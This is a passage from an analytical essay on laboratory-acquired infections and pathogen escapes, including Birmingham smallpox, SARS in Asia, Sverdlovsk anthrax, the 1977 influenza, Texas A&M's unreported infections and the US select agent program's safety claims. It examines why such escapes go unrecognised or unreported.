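Doctors mistook many of the early cases for chickenpox or influenza. By the time they recognised smallpox in late April, at least 25 people had caught it. The final count was 72 or 73, depending on the source. Smallpox was still common in many countries, and Britain had other cases that year unconnected to Birmingham, so most people assumed that a traveller had brought it in. Neither the university nor the city's medical officer held a formal inquiry into how the photographer caught it. The head of the department was concerned that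 the infection might have come from his laboratory, so he asked two outside experts to inspect it. Both were satisfied with its precautions.

Investigators put the evidence together only after Parker fell ill 12 years later. Shooter judged that the photographer had probably caught smallpox from the laboratory, but that it was too late to be certain. The 1966 virus and the laboratory's strain both still existed, but no technique available at the time could tell them apart.

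The two outbreaks involved the same laboratory and the same studio. The largest difference was that the smallpox in 1966 had another believable source. The illness was also milder that year, and because nobody died, doctors had less reason to investigate.

*Smallpox and Its Eradication*, WHO's history of the eradication campaign, lists only four known or suspected laboratory outbreaks of smallpox. All four were in Britain, after smallpox had stopped spreading there. In countries where it was still spreading, investigators could trace a case to a laboratory with any certainty only if the patient worked in one. That difficulty doesn't fully explain why all four were in Britain, because the United States also had laboratories with smallpox virus and no natural smallpox, yet no outbreak of this kind is known there.

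### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

The 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people before WHO declared it under control on 5 July, according to Fleck in WHO's *Bulletin*. Any new case after that was suspicious, but a laboratory was not the only possible source. The following winter, four people in Guangdong province in southern China caught SARS with no link to a laboratory.

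In late August 2003 a graduate student in Singapore who worked on West Nile virus developed a fever. The student had no reason to expect SARS, and a hospital at first sent the student home. A test in early September detected SARS. The student had recently worked in a laboratory that also grew the SARS virus, and investigators found SARS virus in the West Nile samples. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, also mention insufficient training, poor record-keeping and malfunctioning equipment.

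In Taipei that December, a military scientist who studied SARS cleaned up leaked waste in a biosafety level 4 laboratory without full protection. He flew to a conference in Singapore, fell ill around the time of his return and stayed at home for several days before going to hospital. His job made the diagnosis easy, but only once he sought treatment. Blacksell and colleagues list 84 exposed people for Singapore and 74 for Taipei, with no infections beyond the original patients.

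The virus spread further after the Beijing escape. A researcher at China's National Institute of Virology fell ill in late March 2004 and infected her mother and a hospital nurse. The authorities reported the outbreak on 22 April, after doctors suspected SARS in the nurse. By then the researcher had travelled home to Anhui province, her mother had died, and a second researcher at the institute was ill.

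Sources disagree about how many people caught SARS. Manheim and Lewis give two researchers and either six or 11 people in the community, while Blacksell and colleagues list 11 cases in all. WHO's findings explain the difference. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* reported nine cases, two of them researchers. The other seven were the mother, the nurse and five people who had close contact with the nurse, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *SARS Update* (2004) identified as the source of their infections. According to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons for Global Public Health*, WHO later concluded that two more institute workers had probably had SARS in February. Including them brings the total to 11 infections, four among staff and seven outside.

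Investigators found the two February cases only when they tested staff for antibodies. Both people worked in a building that handled the SARS virus and had been ill with similar symptoms when SARS was almost absent from the world, but nobody had made the connection. An escape is easier to trace when the disease is rare elsewhere, but someone still has to suspect it and test for it. The joint Chinese and WHO investigation also found that the institute's parent body had not promptly reported its researchers' illnesses, which, as Jia reported for the news site SciDev.Net, led to further infections.

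The cause was harder to find than the source. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) reported on 5 May that neither of the researchers identified as ill by then was known to have worked with live virus. Investigators eventually judged the most plausible cause to be a batch of supposedly inactivated virus, because the laboratory had not tested it well enough to be sure it was dead. If so, nobody had an accident to report, because the researchers believed the material they were handling was harmless.

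### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock that people usually catch by handling or eating infected animals. In April and May 1979 it killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet industrial city with a military microbiology facility. Reports reached the Western press by early 1980, and the United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals.

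The 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, unlike the smallpox in 1978, could be explained by a natural source, because anthrax occurred among livestock in the region. US officials suspected an accident at a military facility there, but outsiders could not investigate. In May 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted that military work had caused the outbreak.

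His admission did not explain how the outbreak happened. The detailed evidence came from a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, which visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and published its findings in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994).

The team began by working out who had fallen ill. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had taken the hospital records, so they combined an official list of the dead with interviews, gravestones and doctors' notes. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Two local pathologists had also kept notes and tissue from 42 autopsies. Damage to the lymph nodes in the chest indicated that these victims had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them in tainted meat, which normally causes anthrax of the gut or throat.

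The team then worked out where the patients had been during working hours. Most of the patients lived or worked in a narrow band that ran about four kilometres from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Some who worked in the band lived in other parts of the city, so a map of homes alone would have been misleading. Several patients who neither lived nor worked in the band had attended military reserve classes there in early April. Contaminated meat could explain this pattern only if it had reached people in the band and almost nobody on either side of it.

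Farther out, the team found that sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres from the city. Food from the factory canteens and meat from the sellers the human victims used could not explain these deaths.

The researchers compared the band with wind records from the city's airport. On Monday 2 April the wind had blown steadily from the north-north-west, from the facility along the band to the villages. It seldom blew that way during the rest of the month. The first patients fell ill about two days later. A single cloud of spores released that day would explain where and when people fell ill and why livestock died.

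New patients kept falling ill for about six weeks. Meselson and colleagues attributed this to inhaled spores, which experiments on monkeys had shown can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease. The long run of cases had seemed to favour the meat explanation, because a cloud passes in minutes, whereas people could have kept eating from a contaminated supply.

The map does not show what went wrong inside the facility. In *Biohazard* (1999), Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, writes that a worker removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note. The supervisor did not record this in the logbook, according to Alibek, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek was not there and heard the story from others. He also dates the accident to a Friday at the end of March, but the wind evidence points to 2 April. The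 number of deaths is also uncertain, and Manheim and Lewis put it at more than 100.

### The influenza of 1977

Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread. The type known as H1N1 disappeared from people in 1957, when another type replaced it, but returned in 1977. Chinese scientists detected it in May, the Soviet Union reported it in November, and it then spread around the world. Most patients were under about 26, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957 and were still largely immune.

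In 1978 the virologists Katsuhisa Nakajima, Ulrich Desselberger and Peter Palese compared the 1977 virus with stored ones. They cut up each virus's genetic material with an enzyme and separated the pieces into a characteristic pattern of spots. The 1977 virus closely matched strains from about 1950. If it had been spreading unnoticed among people for 27 years, it should have accumulated many more changes. The obvious explanation was that it had been kept in a laboratory freezer.

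No laboratory recorded an accident. In 1978, scientists ruled out a laboratory source, arguing that the laboratories concerned had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. The laboratories themselves supplied this information, and nobody outside appears to have checked it. Laboratories elsewhere also held old H1N1 strains.

The main rival explanation is a vaccine trial. A 1976 outbreak of a related influenza virus at Fort Dix, a US Army base, had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines, and both China and the Soviet Union worked on vaccines made from live, weakened virus. If the virus was not weak enough, volunteers could have passed it on. Researchers might also have infected vaccinated volunteers to test their protection. Palese wrote in 2004 that Chi-Ming Chu, a leading Chinese virologist, had told him the virus came from trials in the Far East involving several thousand military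 recruits. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall considered a vaccine trial more likely than a laboratory accident. They noted that the virus appeared in several parts of north-eastern China at nearly the same time, which fits a trial at many sites better than one infected technician.

The case for a trial is still circumstantial. Chu's remark is second-hand, and no published records identify the trial. The virus could also have spread from one place for weeks before anyone detected it, which would have made it seem to appear in several places at once. Some scientists have suggested that it survived in nature, perhaps in ice or in an animal, but influenza also changes in animals, and nobody has shown that a human strain can return from natural ice. A biological weapon is the least likely explanation, since the virus caused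 mild illness and many adults were immune.

Manheim and Lewis classify the event as an accident in a programme of unclear type, which is about as specific as the evidence allows. If the vaccine explanation is right, the laboratories may have been truthful in reporting no accident, because the staff would have used the virus as they intended but misjudged how safe it was.

### How background disease hides an escape

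These cases differ greatly in how long it took anyone to suspect a laboratory or programme and in how firmly investigators could establish the source.

| Event | Other sources of the disease at the time | Time from first illness to suspicion | Source established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 | None known | About two weeks | Yes, but not the route |
| Beijing, March 2004 | Very rare | About four weeks | Yes, with a probable cause |
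| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax in livestock | Less than a year abroad | Yes, after 13 years |
| Influenza, 1977 | Influenza every year | About a year | No |
| Birmingham, 1966 | Travellers from abroad | Months, but no formal inquiry for 12 years | Probable only |

A short calculation shows why background disease matters so much. Suppose that a laboratory in some city starts an average of ℓ outbreaks of a disease a year, and that other sources start b. If nothing else is known about a new outbreak, the chance that it came from the laboratory is

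ℓ / (ℓ + b).

If the laboratory causes one outbreak a century (ℓ = 0.01), it is equally dangerous however often natural outbreaks occur, but the chance that a new outbreak came from the laboratory depends on the natural rate. That chance is 99 per cent if natural outbreaks occur once in 10,000 years, 1 per cent if they occur once a year, and 0.001 per cent if they occur 1,000 times a year.

Genetic evidence can make a laboratory origin likely even if it was unlikely at first. Suppose a match with the laboratory's strain is 1,000 times as likely if the outbreak came from the laboratory as if it did not. With one natural outbreak a year, a match raises the chance of a laboratory origin from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, but with 1,000 a year it raises the chance only to about 1 per cent. When natural outbreaks are that common, a doctor has little reason to send a sample for sequencing, so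 nobody may look for a match.

An unusual strain can make an escape noticeable even when the disease is familiar. In 2007 foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, broke out on farms near a British site where laboratories handled the virus. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, the strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, but manufacturers still used it to make vaccine. Investigators traced the outbreak to a leaking waste pipe. The 1977 influenza was also noticeable because its strain was old. If the freezer had held a strain from 1976, the virus would have looked like any other that winter.

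### What is missing from the list of known escapes

If easily traced escapes are more likely to be recognised, they will be over-represented among the known ones. Blacksell and colleagues' list of escapes from 2000 to 2021 fits this expectation. Five of the 16 escapes on it have a known number of human cases above zero. Three are the SARS escapes, and a fourth involved a laboratory strain of type 2 poliovirus in India, where natural type 2 polio had already disappeared. The fifth is the brucellosis outbreak in Lanzhou. Brucellosis is common in Chinese livestock, but this outbreak was by far the largest of the five.

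Five events are too few to prove anything about escapes in general, and the pattern could have causes other than detection. Laboratories may have worked more with SARS than with common infections in the months after the epidemic, and journalists and regulators pay more attention to frightening diseases. But the histories of individual escapes independently support detection as an explanation, especially the contrast between 1966 and 1978 in Birmingham.

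Differences in recognition can greatly distort a list of known escapes. Suppose a rare pathogen and a common one each escape 20 times, and investigators recognise 90 per cent of the rare pathogen's escapes and 5 per cent of the common one's. The list will contain 18 escapes of the rare pathogen and one of the common one. A reader who took the list for a fair sample would conclude that the rare pathogen escapes 18 times as often. The list would not show which laboratories most needed better precautions.

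This reasoning gives no estimate of how many escapes are missing from the record, since a common pathogen with no known escapes may have had many or none. Most outbreaks of common diseases have natural causes, so the reasoning also does not justify attributing any particular outbreak to a laboratory.

### Would a large escape always be noticed?

One could object that these gaps concern small events, and that a few missed infections may not matter much because an escape that made thousands of people ill could not stay hidden.

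Thousands of extra patients are hard to overlook, and the Lanzhou brucellosis outbreak did come to light even though the disease was common in China, but it took months. A vaccine plant, which Blacksell and colleagues report had used expired disinfectant, released the bacteria in July and August 2019. Health officials began to recognise the outbreak in November, after people at a neighbouring veterinary research institute tested positive. Those people were among the most likely to think of brucellosis and to be able to test for it.

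People can notice an outbreak at once and still take years to establish whether it came from a laboratory. Doctors around the world noticed the 1977 influenza, which infected millions, but its source is still disputed nearly half a century later. At Sverdlovsk, doctors knew within days that people were dying of anthrax, but the state controlled the records and offered a natural explanation. The 1966 smallpox outbreak spread to more than 70 people without prompting a formal inquiry into its source. In each case, some people suspected a laboratory within about a year, but a list of confirmed escapes would have had to leave out the outbreak for more than a decade.

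The source of a large outbreak can also be harder to find. When a single patient works above a smallpox laboratory, the laboratory is the obvious place to look. But by the time an infection has reached several countries, the first patients may have recovered without being tested, and investigators may not know which city to start in.

The objection is strongest for severe diseases that no longer occur naturally. The number of laboratories known to hold smallpox virus fell from 13 in 1978 to seven in 1979, and later to two. A smallpox diagnosis today would set off an international investigation. The absence of known cases since 1978 is therefore good evidence that the remaining stocks have not caused an outbreak. It is weaker evidence that no vaccinated laboratory staff have been infected, because they might have mild symptoms or none. For a laboratory that works with seasonal influenza, the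 absence of known escapes would be weak evidence even that no outbreak had occurred, because an escaped strain could spread widely and be mistaken for ordinary seasonal flu.

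## Texas A&M, 2006–2007: infections that the law required the university to report

A government can get more infections on record by requiring laboratories to report them. The United States does this for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as posing a severe threat. Under rules that follow a 2002 act of Congress, a laboratory that discovers an exposure must notify the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture immediately and file a form within seven days.

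In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory and three others tested positive for Q fever. The university did not report these cases to federal regulators for about a year. The fullest account is *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony to the House of Representatives by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO had asked the university about exposures in 2006 and was told of none.

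### From exposure to disclosure

On 9 February 2006 the worker helped with an experiment in which mice breathed in a mist of *Brucella*, and she cleaned the chamber afterwards. She had a doctorate and had run a biosafety level 2 laboratory for five years, but she normally worked with the tuberculosis bacterium, which usually infects people when they inhale it. Her respirator and loose-fitting glasses would have been adequate for tuberculosis, but *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that it had entered through hers. Nobody had trained her to work with *Brucella*, and she had no federal authorisation to do so.

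CDC inspectors made a routine visit on 22 February, 13 days later. The worker still felt well and nobody in the laboratory knew of the exposure, so the inspectors had no way to find out about it. (GAO's closing remarks put this inspection in April, when she was already ill, but its detailed chronology gives the February date.)

She fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and her doctor thought she had influenza. She did not improve, and she remembered the *Brucella* experiment only after a specialist found an unidentified microbe in her blood. The state's public health laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April. CDC told GAO that if she had not remembered, the infection might have spread to her nervous system or the lining of her heart.

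On 3 April, a hospital telephoned a professor and the university's biosafety officer to say that three of the professor's staff had tested positive for Q fever, according to the Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*.

GAO's staff visited in November 2006 and met all the key officials who knew about these events. When the staff asked whether any laboratory worker had been exposed to a select agent, the officials disclosed nothing.

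The Sunshine Project, a small non-profit group in Austin, Texas, says it first requested records about the infections in October 2006, a month before GAO's visit. Its director, Edward Hammond, tracked the safety of research on potential biological weapons, mainly by requesting documents. Federal guidelines require many institutions that do genetic engineering to have a biosafety committee and to release its minutes to anyone who asks. Hammond (2007) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* that the group had filed more than 1,000 requests. The group began looking at Texas A&M while reviewing laboratories that hoped to host a new national biodefence centre, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007).

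The university released e-mails about the *Brucella* infection on 10 April 2007, under the Texas public records law, and reported the case to CDC that month. CDC inspectors arrived on 16 April and found medical records showing that several workers had raised levels of antibodies to the Q fever bacterium. The university reported those cases on 24 April. The Sunshine Project obtained its own documents on the Q fever cases in June and published them. CDC had found the Q fever cases before the public heard of them, but its inspectors had returned only because the *Brucella* infection had been disclosed.

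The penalties grew as CDC learned more. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* describes an order on 20 April to stop work with *Brucella* and another on 30 June to stop work with all select agents. CDC had never before issued such a broad suspension. In July it sent 18 investigators. According to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), they found that researchers had done experiments without approval, that unapproved people had had access to select agents at least seven times, and that three vials were missing. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine.

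### Late diagnosis and an unclear definition

The failures in this case need different remedies. Until mid-April 2006, the main problem was that the patient, her colleagues and her doctor had not recognised the infection, so nobody could report it. Training in the symptoms of brucellosis, or a list of the laboratory's microbes for her doctor, might have led to a diagnosis weeks earlier, but a heavier fine for failing to report would have made no difference.

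Eddie Davis, the university's interim president, said the university had believed it needed to report only confirmed illness, and none of the three workers infected with Q fever had become ill. About half of the people who catch Q fever never show symptoms, so this rule would leave about half of all Q fever infections off the record, even if every laboratory reported every confirmed illness.

The university knew of these cases because it tested the blood of staff who worked with the bacterium. Davis said this went beyond the usual standard at other laboratories. If he was right, a laboratory that did less testing could have had as many infections without knowing of any to report. CDC later found raised antibodies in 17 per cent of the people who had been in the university's Q fever laboratories.

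Such results are hard to interpret because a rise above someone's earlier antibody level suggests an exposure but does not show when or where it happened. The university argued that one worker had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and that another had shown high antibody levels for years. CDC still believed the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. Experts told GAO that many of the antibody tests had not been validated, and CDC agreed that its rules needed clearer terms.

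After CDC found the medical records, the university at first reported every new raised result. It then told CDC that an exposure should count only once the person had symptoms, and it stopped reporting exposures without symptoms. CDC objected that waiting for symptoms could lead to a worker's death and, if the disease was contagious, endanger other people. The number of reported exposures would have fallen over those months whether or not the laboratories had become safer.

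The regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal rules, now defines occupational exposure by contact with the agent, whether or not the worker becomes ill. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced the removal of three *Brucella* species from the list from January 2025. Infections with those species no longer count towards the programme's totals, although the bacteria are as dangerous to laboratory workers as before.

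### Keeping quiet

Confusion over the definition cannot explain why the university failed to report the *Brucella* infection. The worker was seriously ill and a state laboratory had confirmed the cause, so the case met even the university's own standard. Confusion is an even less plausible explanation for how officials answered GAO in November 2006, because GAO asked about exposures in general and the officials present knew of a worker who had been ill.

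The university's leaders blamed incompetence. Its chancellor, Mike McKinney, said that people should not assume a conspiracy, according to Inside Higher Ed, and Davis told Congress that an internal investigation had found human error. The biosafety officer's account gives this some support. He told GAO that he had no training in biosafety and took the job when his predecessor retired. He was also deputy to the official responsible for dealing with the select agent programme, but did not know what that role involved.

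Other evidence suggests that officials knew they were required to report. Hammond told the journalist Sherwood Ross that the released e-mails showed officials discussing the federal duty to report (Ross 2007, *Student Gets Brucella During Bioweapons Experiment*). In August 2007 the biosafety officer gave GAO a report on his investigation of the *Brucella* case. The report was dated 17 June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university did not explain the discrepancy. This evidence does not establish whether anyone deliberately decided not to report the infections, or who made that decision if so.

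GAO said an institution might not report because of bad publicity, questions from the funding agency that could end in suspended work or refused grants, and the common assumption that an infected worker was at fault. Manheim and Lewis gave similar reasons. GAO took its reasons from the literature and general opinion rather than from a survey, and acknowledged that there was little information on the subject. The Belgian survey gives these reasons some support, since some of the staff surveyed had kept incidents quiet out of fear or shame.

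Texas A&M had a lot to lose. It led a research centre with an $18 million federal grant, and the Sunshine Project was reviewing it, among other laboratories, as a possible host for the national biodefence centre. These interests fit GAO's first two reasons, though they do not prove that officials acted on them. Blame of the worker is a less likely explanation, because university officials already knew about the infections and did not report them.

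### Inspections that relied on being told

Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the hearing, said that CDC's routine inspection of Texas A&M in 2006 found only minor problems (*Opening Statement of Chairman Bart Stupak*, 2007). A three-day inspection there in April 2007 found numerous serious ones. Conditions may have worsened between the two inspections, but by the second, the inspectors also knew that a worker had been infected and that the university had not reported it.

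At the hearing in October 2007, members of Congress asked why a small advocacy group had uncovered the infections when CDC had not. According to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (2007), Sushil Sharma of GAO replied that inspectors depend on documents and honest reporting. CDC promised to interview more laboratory staff and read more records. Interviews could reveal accidents that workers know about but managers have not reported. Reading more records helps only if someone has written the accident down, and the Sunshine Project said that Texas A&M had produced no accident reports on either event, only a few e-mails.

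For the same hearing, CDC (2007) stated that there had been three confirmed releases, all contained, and no confirmed thefts or losses among about 400 registered organisations in four years. But GAO testified that if other laboratories had similar breaches, they were not reporting them and CDC was not finding them.

Records requests can also miss accidents. Hammond told Congress that the public could learn of accidents only at laboratories that recorded them and were subject to a strong public records law. Many private laboratories are not. He warned that the accidents on his list therefore came mostly from the more open institutions.

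### What the fine taught other laboratories

The fine was the largest yet for select agent violations. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reported that the rules allowed $500,000 for each violation and that officials had counted over a dozen, which implies a maximum of more than $6 million. The university's new president, Elsa Murano, had proposed the $1 million herself so that research could restart sooner. The suspended work made up about 1 per cent of the university's $570 million annual research spending, so the fine equalled roughly nine weeks of spending on that work.

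Other laboratories could have concluded from this case either that they should report infections or that they should conceal them. Texas A&M broke the law by not reporting and was fined for it. But it had also stayed silent for a year without being punished, and its troubles began when the infection became known. Because the fine also covered unapproved experiments, outsiders could not tell how much the university would have saved by reporting the infection in April 2006.

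The choice can be put as a simple comparison. Let D be what disclosure costs a laboratory, F what it costs to be caught hiding an infection, and q the chance of being caught. A laboratory that considered only its own costs would stay silent if

qF < D.

If F is $1 million and q is 10 per cent, the expected fine for staying silent is $100,000. Texas A&M received at least $284,000 a year from the National Institutes of Health for *Brucella* research alone, according to Hammond, so the risk of losing one such grant could outweigh the risk of the fine. Being caught also led to the resignation of two senior officials, extensive bad press and a suspension that had lasted nearly eight months when the university announced the fine and was still in force. Hammond thought that publicity deterred laboratories more than fines did. But publicity also raises D, since a laboratory that reports an infection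 promptly may end up in the news as well. The chance of being caught may have fallen around the time of the fine, because the Sunshine Project suspended operations that month.

There is some evidence that laboratories learned to report incidents. Stupak said that CDC had received more than 100 incident reports in four years, over a third of them from 2007. Hammond credited the increase to the Texas A&M revelations, and according to Inside Higher Ed, many people at the hearing agreed that reports had risen since then. Texas A&M filed some of the new reports itself. The increase came before the fine, so at most it shows the effect of the publicity and the suspension.

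Reports kept rising after the fine, from 71 in 2007 to 243 in 2009, according to documents that CDC (2017) released. But 102 of the 2009 reports concerned unregistered laboratories, which had little in common with a university research programme. Most were clinical laboratories that had found a select agent in a patient's sample. CDC had also published new guidance on reporting one week after the university announced the fine. CDC staff attributed the rise to guidance and outreach, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). The totals don't show how much of the rise was due to the fine and how much to clearer instructions.

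Other evidence suggests that laboratories still saw disclosure as risky. For *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) asked 21 registered organisations what might discourage reporting. Eight named fear of negative consequences, such as punishment or a damaged reputation. Eleven suggested ensuring that people could report without punishment. The sample was small and not random, and the question covered possible obstacles as well as ones the organisations had experienced. The answers may also understate the fear, because few organisations would tell a federal inspector that they had not reported an accident.

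CDC had asked for the survey because it suspected that organisations with no reports for several years might be hiding incidents. Of 275 organisations, 201 had reported nothing from 2013 to 2015. Seven of the 21 surveyed had never reported anything, although they had been registered for an average of 12 years. They were smaller, with an average of three laboratories against nine at the others, so they had fewer opportunities for an accident. The Inspector General found no evidence that any of the 21 were under-reporting. For the seven that had never reported, however, that conclusion rested on their own statements and on CDC's inspectors not having cited them for failing to report, a check that Texas A&M would also have passed at the end of 2006.

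## The US select agent programme's yearly statement of no deaths and no spread

CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories holding select agents. In its report for 2024, the programme states that since it began in 2003 there have been "no deaths among laboratory workers" due to work with select agents in regulated laboratories. It adds that this work has caused no reported illness or death in the general public and no outbreak of animal or plant disease.

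The yearly statement is a zero-incident claim with a different threshold for each group. One reported illness among the public, an outbreak in animals or plants, or the death of a laboratory worker would make it false. The programme's reports to Congress for 2003 to 2015, released by CDC (2017), list 16 workers who fell ill with diseases such as brucellosis, tularaemia and Q fever. The cause of one case was still under investigation when the report on it appeared. At least three of the 16 worked in veterinary clinics that did not have to register.

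Doctors can usually cure these diseases with antibiotics, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence that infections are rare. Even if each illness had carried a 5 per cent risk of death, there would have been a 44 per cent chance that all 16 workers survived.

### What counts as a release

An organisation must register to keep or work with select agents. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered, and 8,902 people had approval to handle the agents. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it tells the programme and then destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory. Every laboratory, registered or not, must immediately report a theft, loss or release.

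A loss is a failure to account for material. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. In one case the laboratory later recovered the material, and the other eight were due to record-keeping errors.

A release is an event that exposes a worker or lets an agent past the primary barriers, such as safety cabinets and sealed containers. A needlestick or a bite from an infected animal counts even if nothing leaves the room, so most releases are exposures rather than escapes.

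The programme received 273 reports of releases in 2024. It agreed with the laboratories that 42 carried little or no risk of exposure, and it classed the other 231 as exposures. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and none became ill. In 2023 there were 215 reports and one worker fell ill, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

Most of these reports come from laboratories not registered with the programme. Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs* quotes the official figures for 2018, and the reports to Congress give the figures for earlier years.

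| Year | Release reports | From registered laboratories | From unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 235 | 111 | 124 (53%) |
| 2015 | 201 | 90 | 111 (55%) |
| 2018 | 193 | 66 | 127 (66%) |
| 2024 | 273 | 83 | 190 (70%) |

The 2015 figures leave out 32 reports that did not meet the definition of a release, so the years are not exactly comparable. But the total was higher in 2024 than in 2011 even though registered laboratories reported fewer releases.

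In a typical case at an unregistered laboratory, a hospital technician grows bacteria from a patient's blood on an open bench and learns only later that they are *Brucella*. Of the 111 reports from such laboratories in 2015, 109 involved work outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Several people may have been in the room, which helps explain why unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical attention in 2024. The yearly total therefore depends heavily on how many infected patients hospitals test, and is a poor measure of safety in research laboratories.

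According to the North Carolina Division of Public Health, handling *Brucella* on an open bench was still the most commonly reported laboratory exposure, so the total will probably fall now that three *Brucella* species are off the list.

### Exposures that nobody noticed

The programme has fairly good evidence about what happens after a laboratory notices an exposure. In 2024, laboratories followed up the people involved in 224 releases, and none became ill. By the rule of three, the risk that such a release leads to a recorded illness is at most about 1.3 per cent. Other years fit this result. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) reported one illness and 158 releases for 2020, and the total for 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2024 is two illnesses in 839 reported releases. Many of the people exposed took antibiotics, and the risk without treatment could be much higher.

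They also leave out exposures that nobody noticed, which caused most of the infections in the surveys since 1950. In 2015, routine blood tests showed that three workers at two organisations had developed antibodies to a select agent, though nobody could identify an incident that explained them. The programme asks laboratories to report such results but does not require them to test staff every year, and some do not.

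When a blood test is positive, the programme has to decide whether the infection came from the laboratory, and its decisions have varied. In 2012 two workers developed antibodies to the Q fever bacterium, and one of them had been ill. One worked with vaccine strains and the other treated large animals as a vet, so both had another possible source of infection, and the programme recorded no confirmed releases that year. In 2014 it counted a worker who had antibodies but no symptoms. The doubts in 2012 were reasonable, but a count that leaves out doubtful cases can be zero in a year when workers caught infections in the laboratory.

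### A death from a strain outside the rules

In September 2009 a 60-year-old researcher at the University of Chicago died after working with a weakened strain of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague. *U of Chicago plague researcher dies of probably lab acquired infection* (Thomas, 2009) named him as Malcolm Casadaban, a professor of molecular genetics.

CDC's *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain* reports that he went to a clinic on 10 September with a fever, aches and a cough. A doctor suspected influenza or a similar infection and referred him to an emergency department, but he did not go. An ambulance took him to hospital on 13 September. Staff first treated him for heart failure, then gave him antibiotics once they suspected an infection. He died about 13 hours after he arrived.

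Neither the clinic nor the hospital had recorded his occupation. Three days after his death, an emergency doctor learned he had worked in a laboratory that studied dangerous bacteria, and on 18 September genetic sequencing pointed to plague. Investigators never found out how he caught it. His family and colleagues knew of no accident, and the laboratory's injury log had no recent entries. He had missed some required safety training and did not always wear gloves.

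The strain was weak because it lacked genes that help the bacterium obtain iron. Tests after his death showed that he had hereditary haemochromatosis, apparently undiagnosed, which makes the body store too much iron. The iron in his blood was more than three times the upper limit of normal, and it may have supplied what the bacteria could not obtain for themselves. Frank, Schneewind and Shieh (2011) reported animal experiments that support this explanation, in which the strain grew and spread more in animals first given extra iron. CDC still called it only a possible explanation. He also had diabetes, which can make infections worse, and a second kind of bacterium in his blood may have contributed.

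His death does not contradict the programme's statement, because the strain was not legally a select agent. The regulations let the programme exclude weakened strains that do not pose a severe threat. According to the government's *Notification of Exclusion*, the exclusion for plague strains without these genes took effect on 14 March 2003, six years before he died. The programme's report to Congress for 2009 lists one confirmed release, which gave a worker tularaemia, and does not mention the death in Chicago. His death would have counted if he had caught the fully virulent strain that another laboratory used on a different floor of the building.

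There were good reasons to exclude the strain. When CDC injected mice with the bacteria that had infected him, fewer than 3 per cent died, even at doses of 100 million. A dose of 100 or fewer of the virulent strain was enough to kill half the mice. After his death, the University of Chicago's *Rare infection may have caused death of Chicago scientist* noted that the weakened strain was not known to make healthy adults ill and that some countries had used it as a live vaccine. But the absence of known illness among people with normal iron levels is little evidence about the risk to someone with haemochromatosis.

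The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* still lists weakened plague strains. The programme could keep that exclusion and mention, beside its claim, the man who died of plague after working with plague bacteria. Without such a note, a reader could easily take "no deaths among laboratory workers" to mean that no such death had occurred.

### Infected monkeys at Tulane

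The part of the claim about animal outbreaks is harder to defend. At the Tulane National Primate Research Center in Louisiana, staff were using mice to develop a vaccine against *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a tropical soil bacterium that causes melioidosis, which can kill people and animals. The centre's breeding colony was a mile from the laboratory. In November 2014 two primates in the colony became ill and one died, according to a letter from the Louisiana Department of Health and Hospitals (2015).

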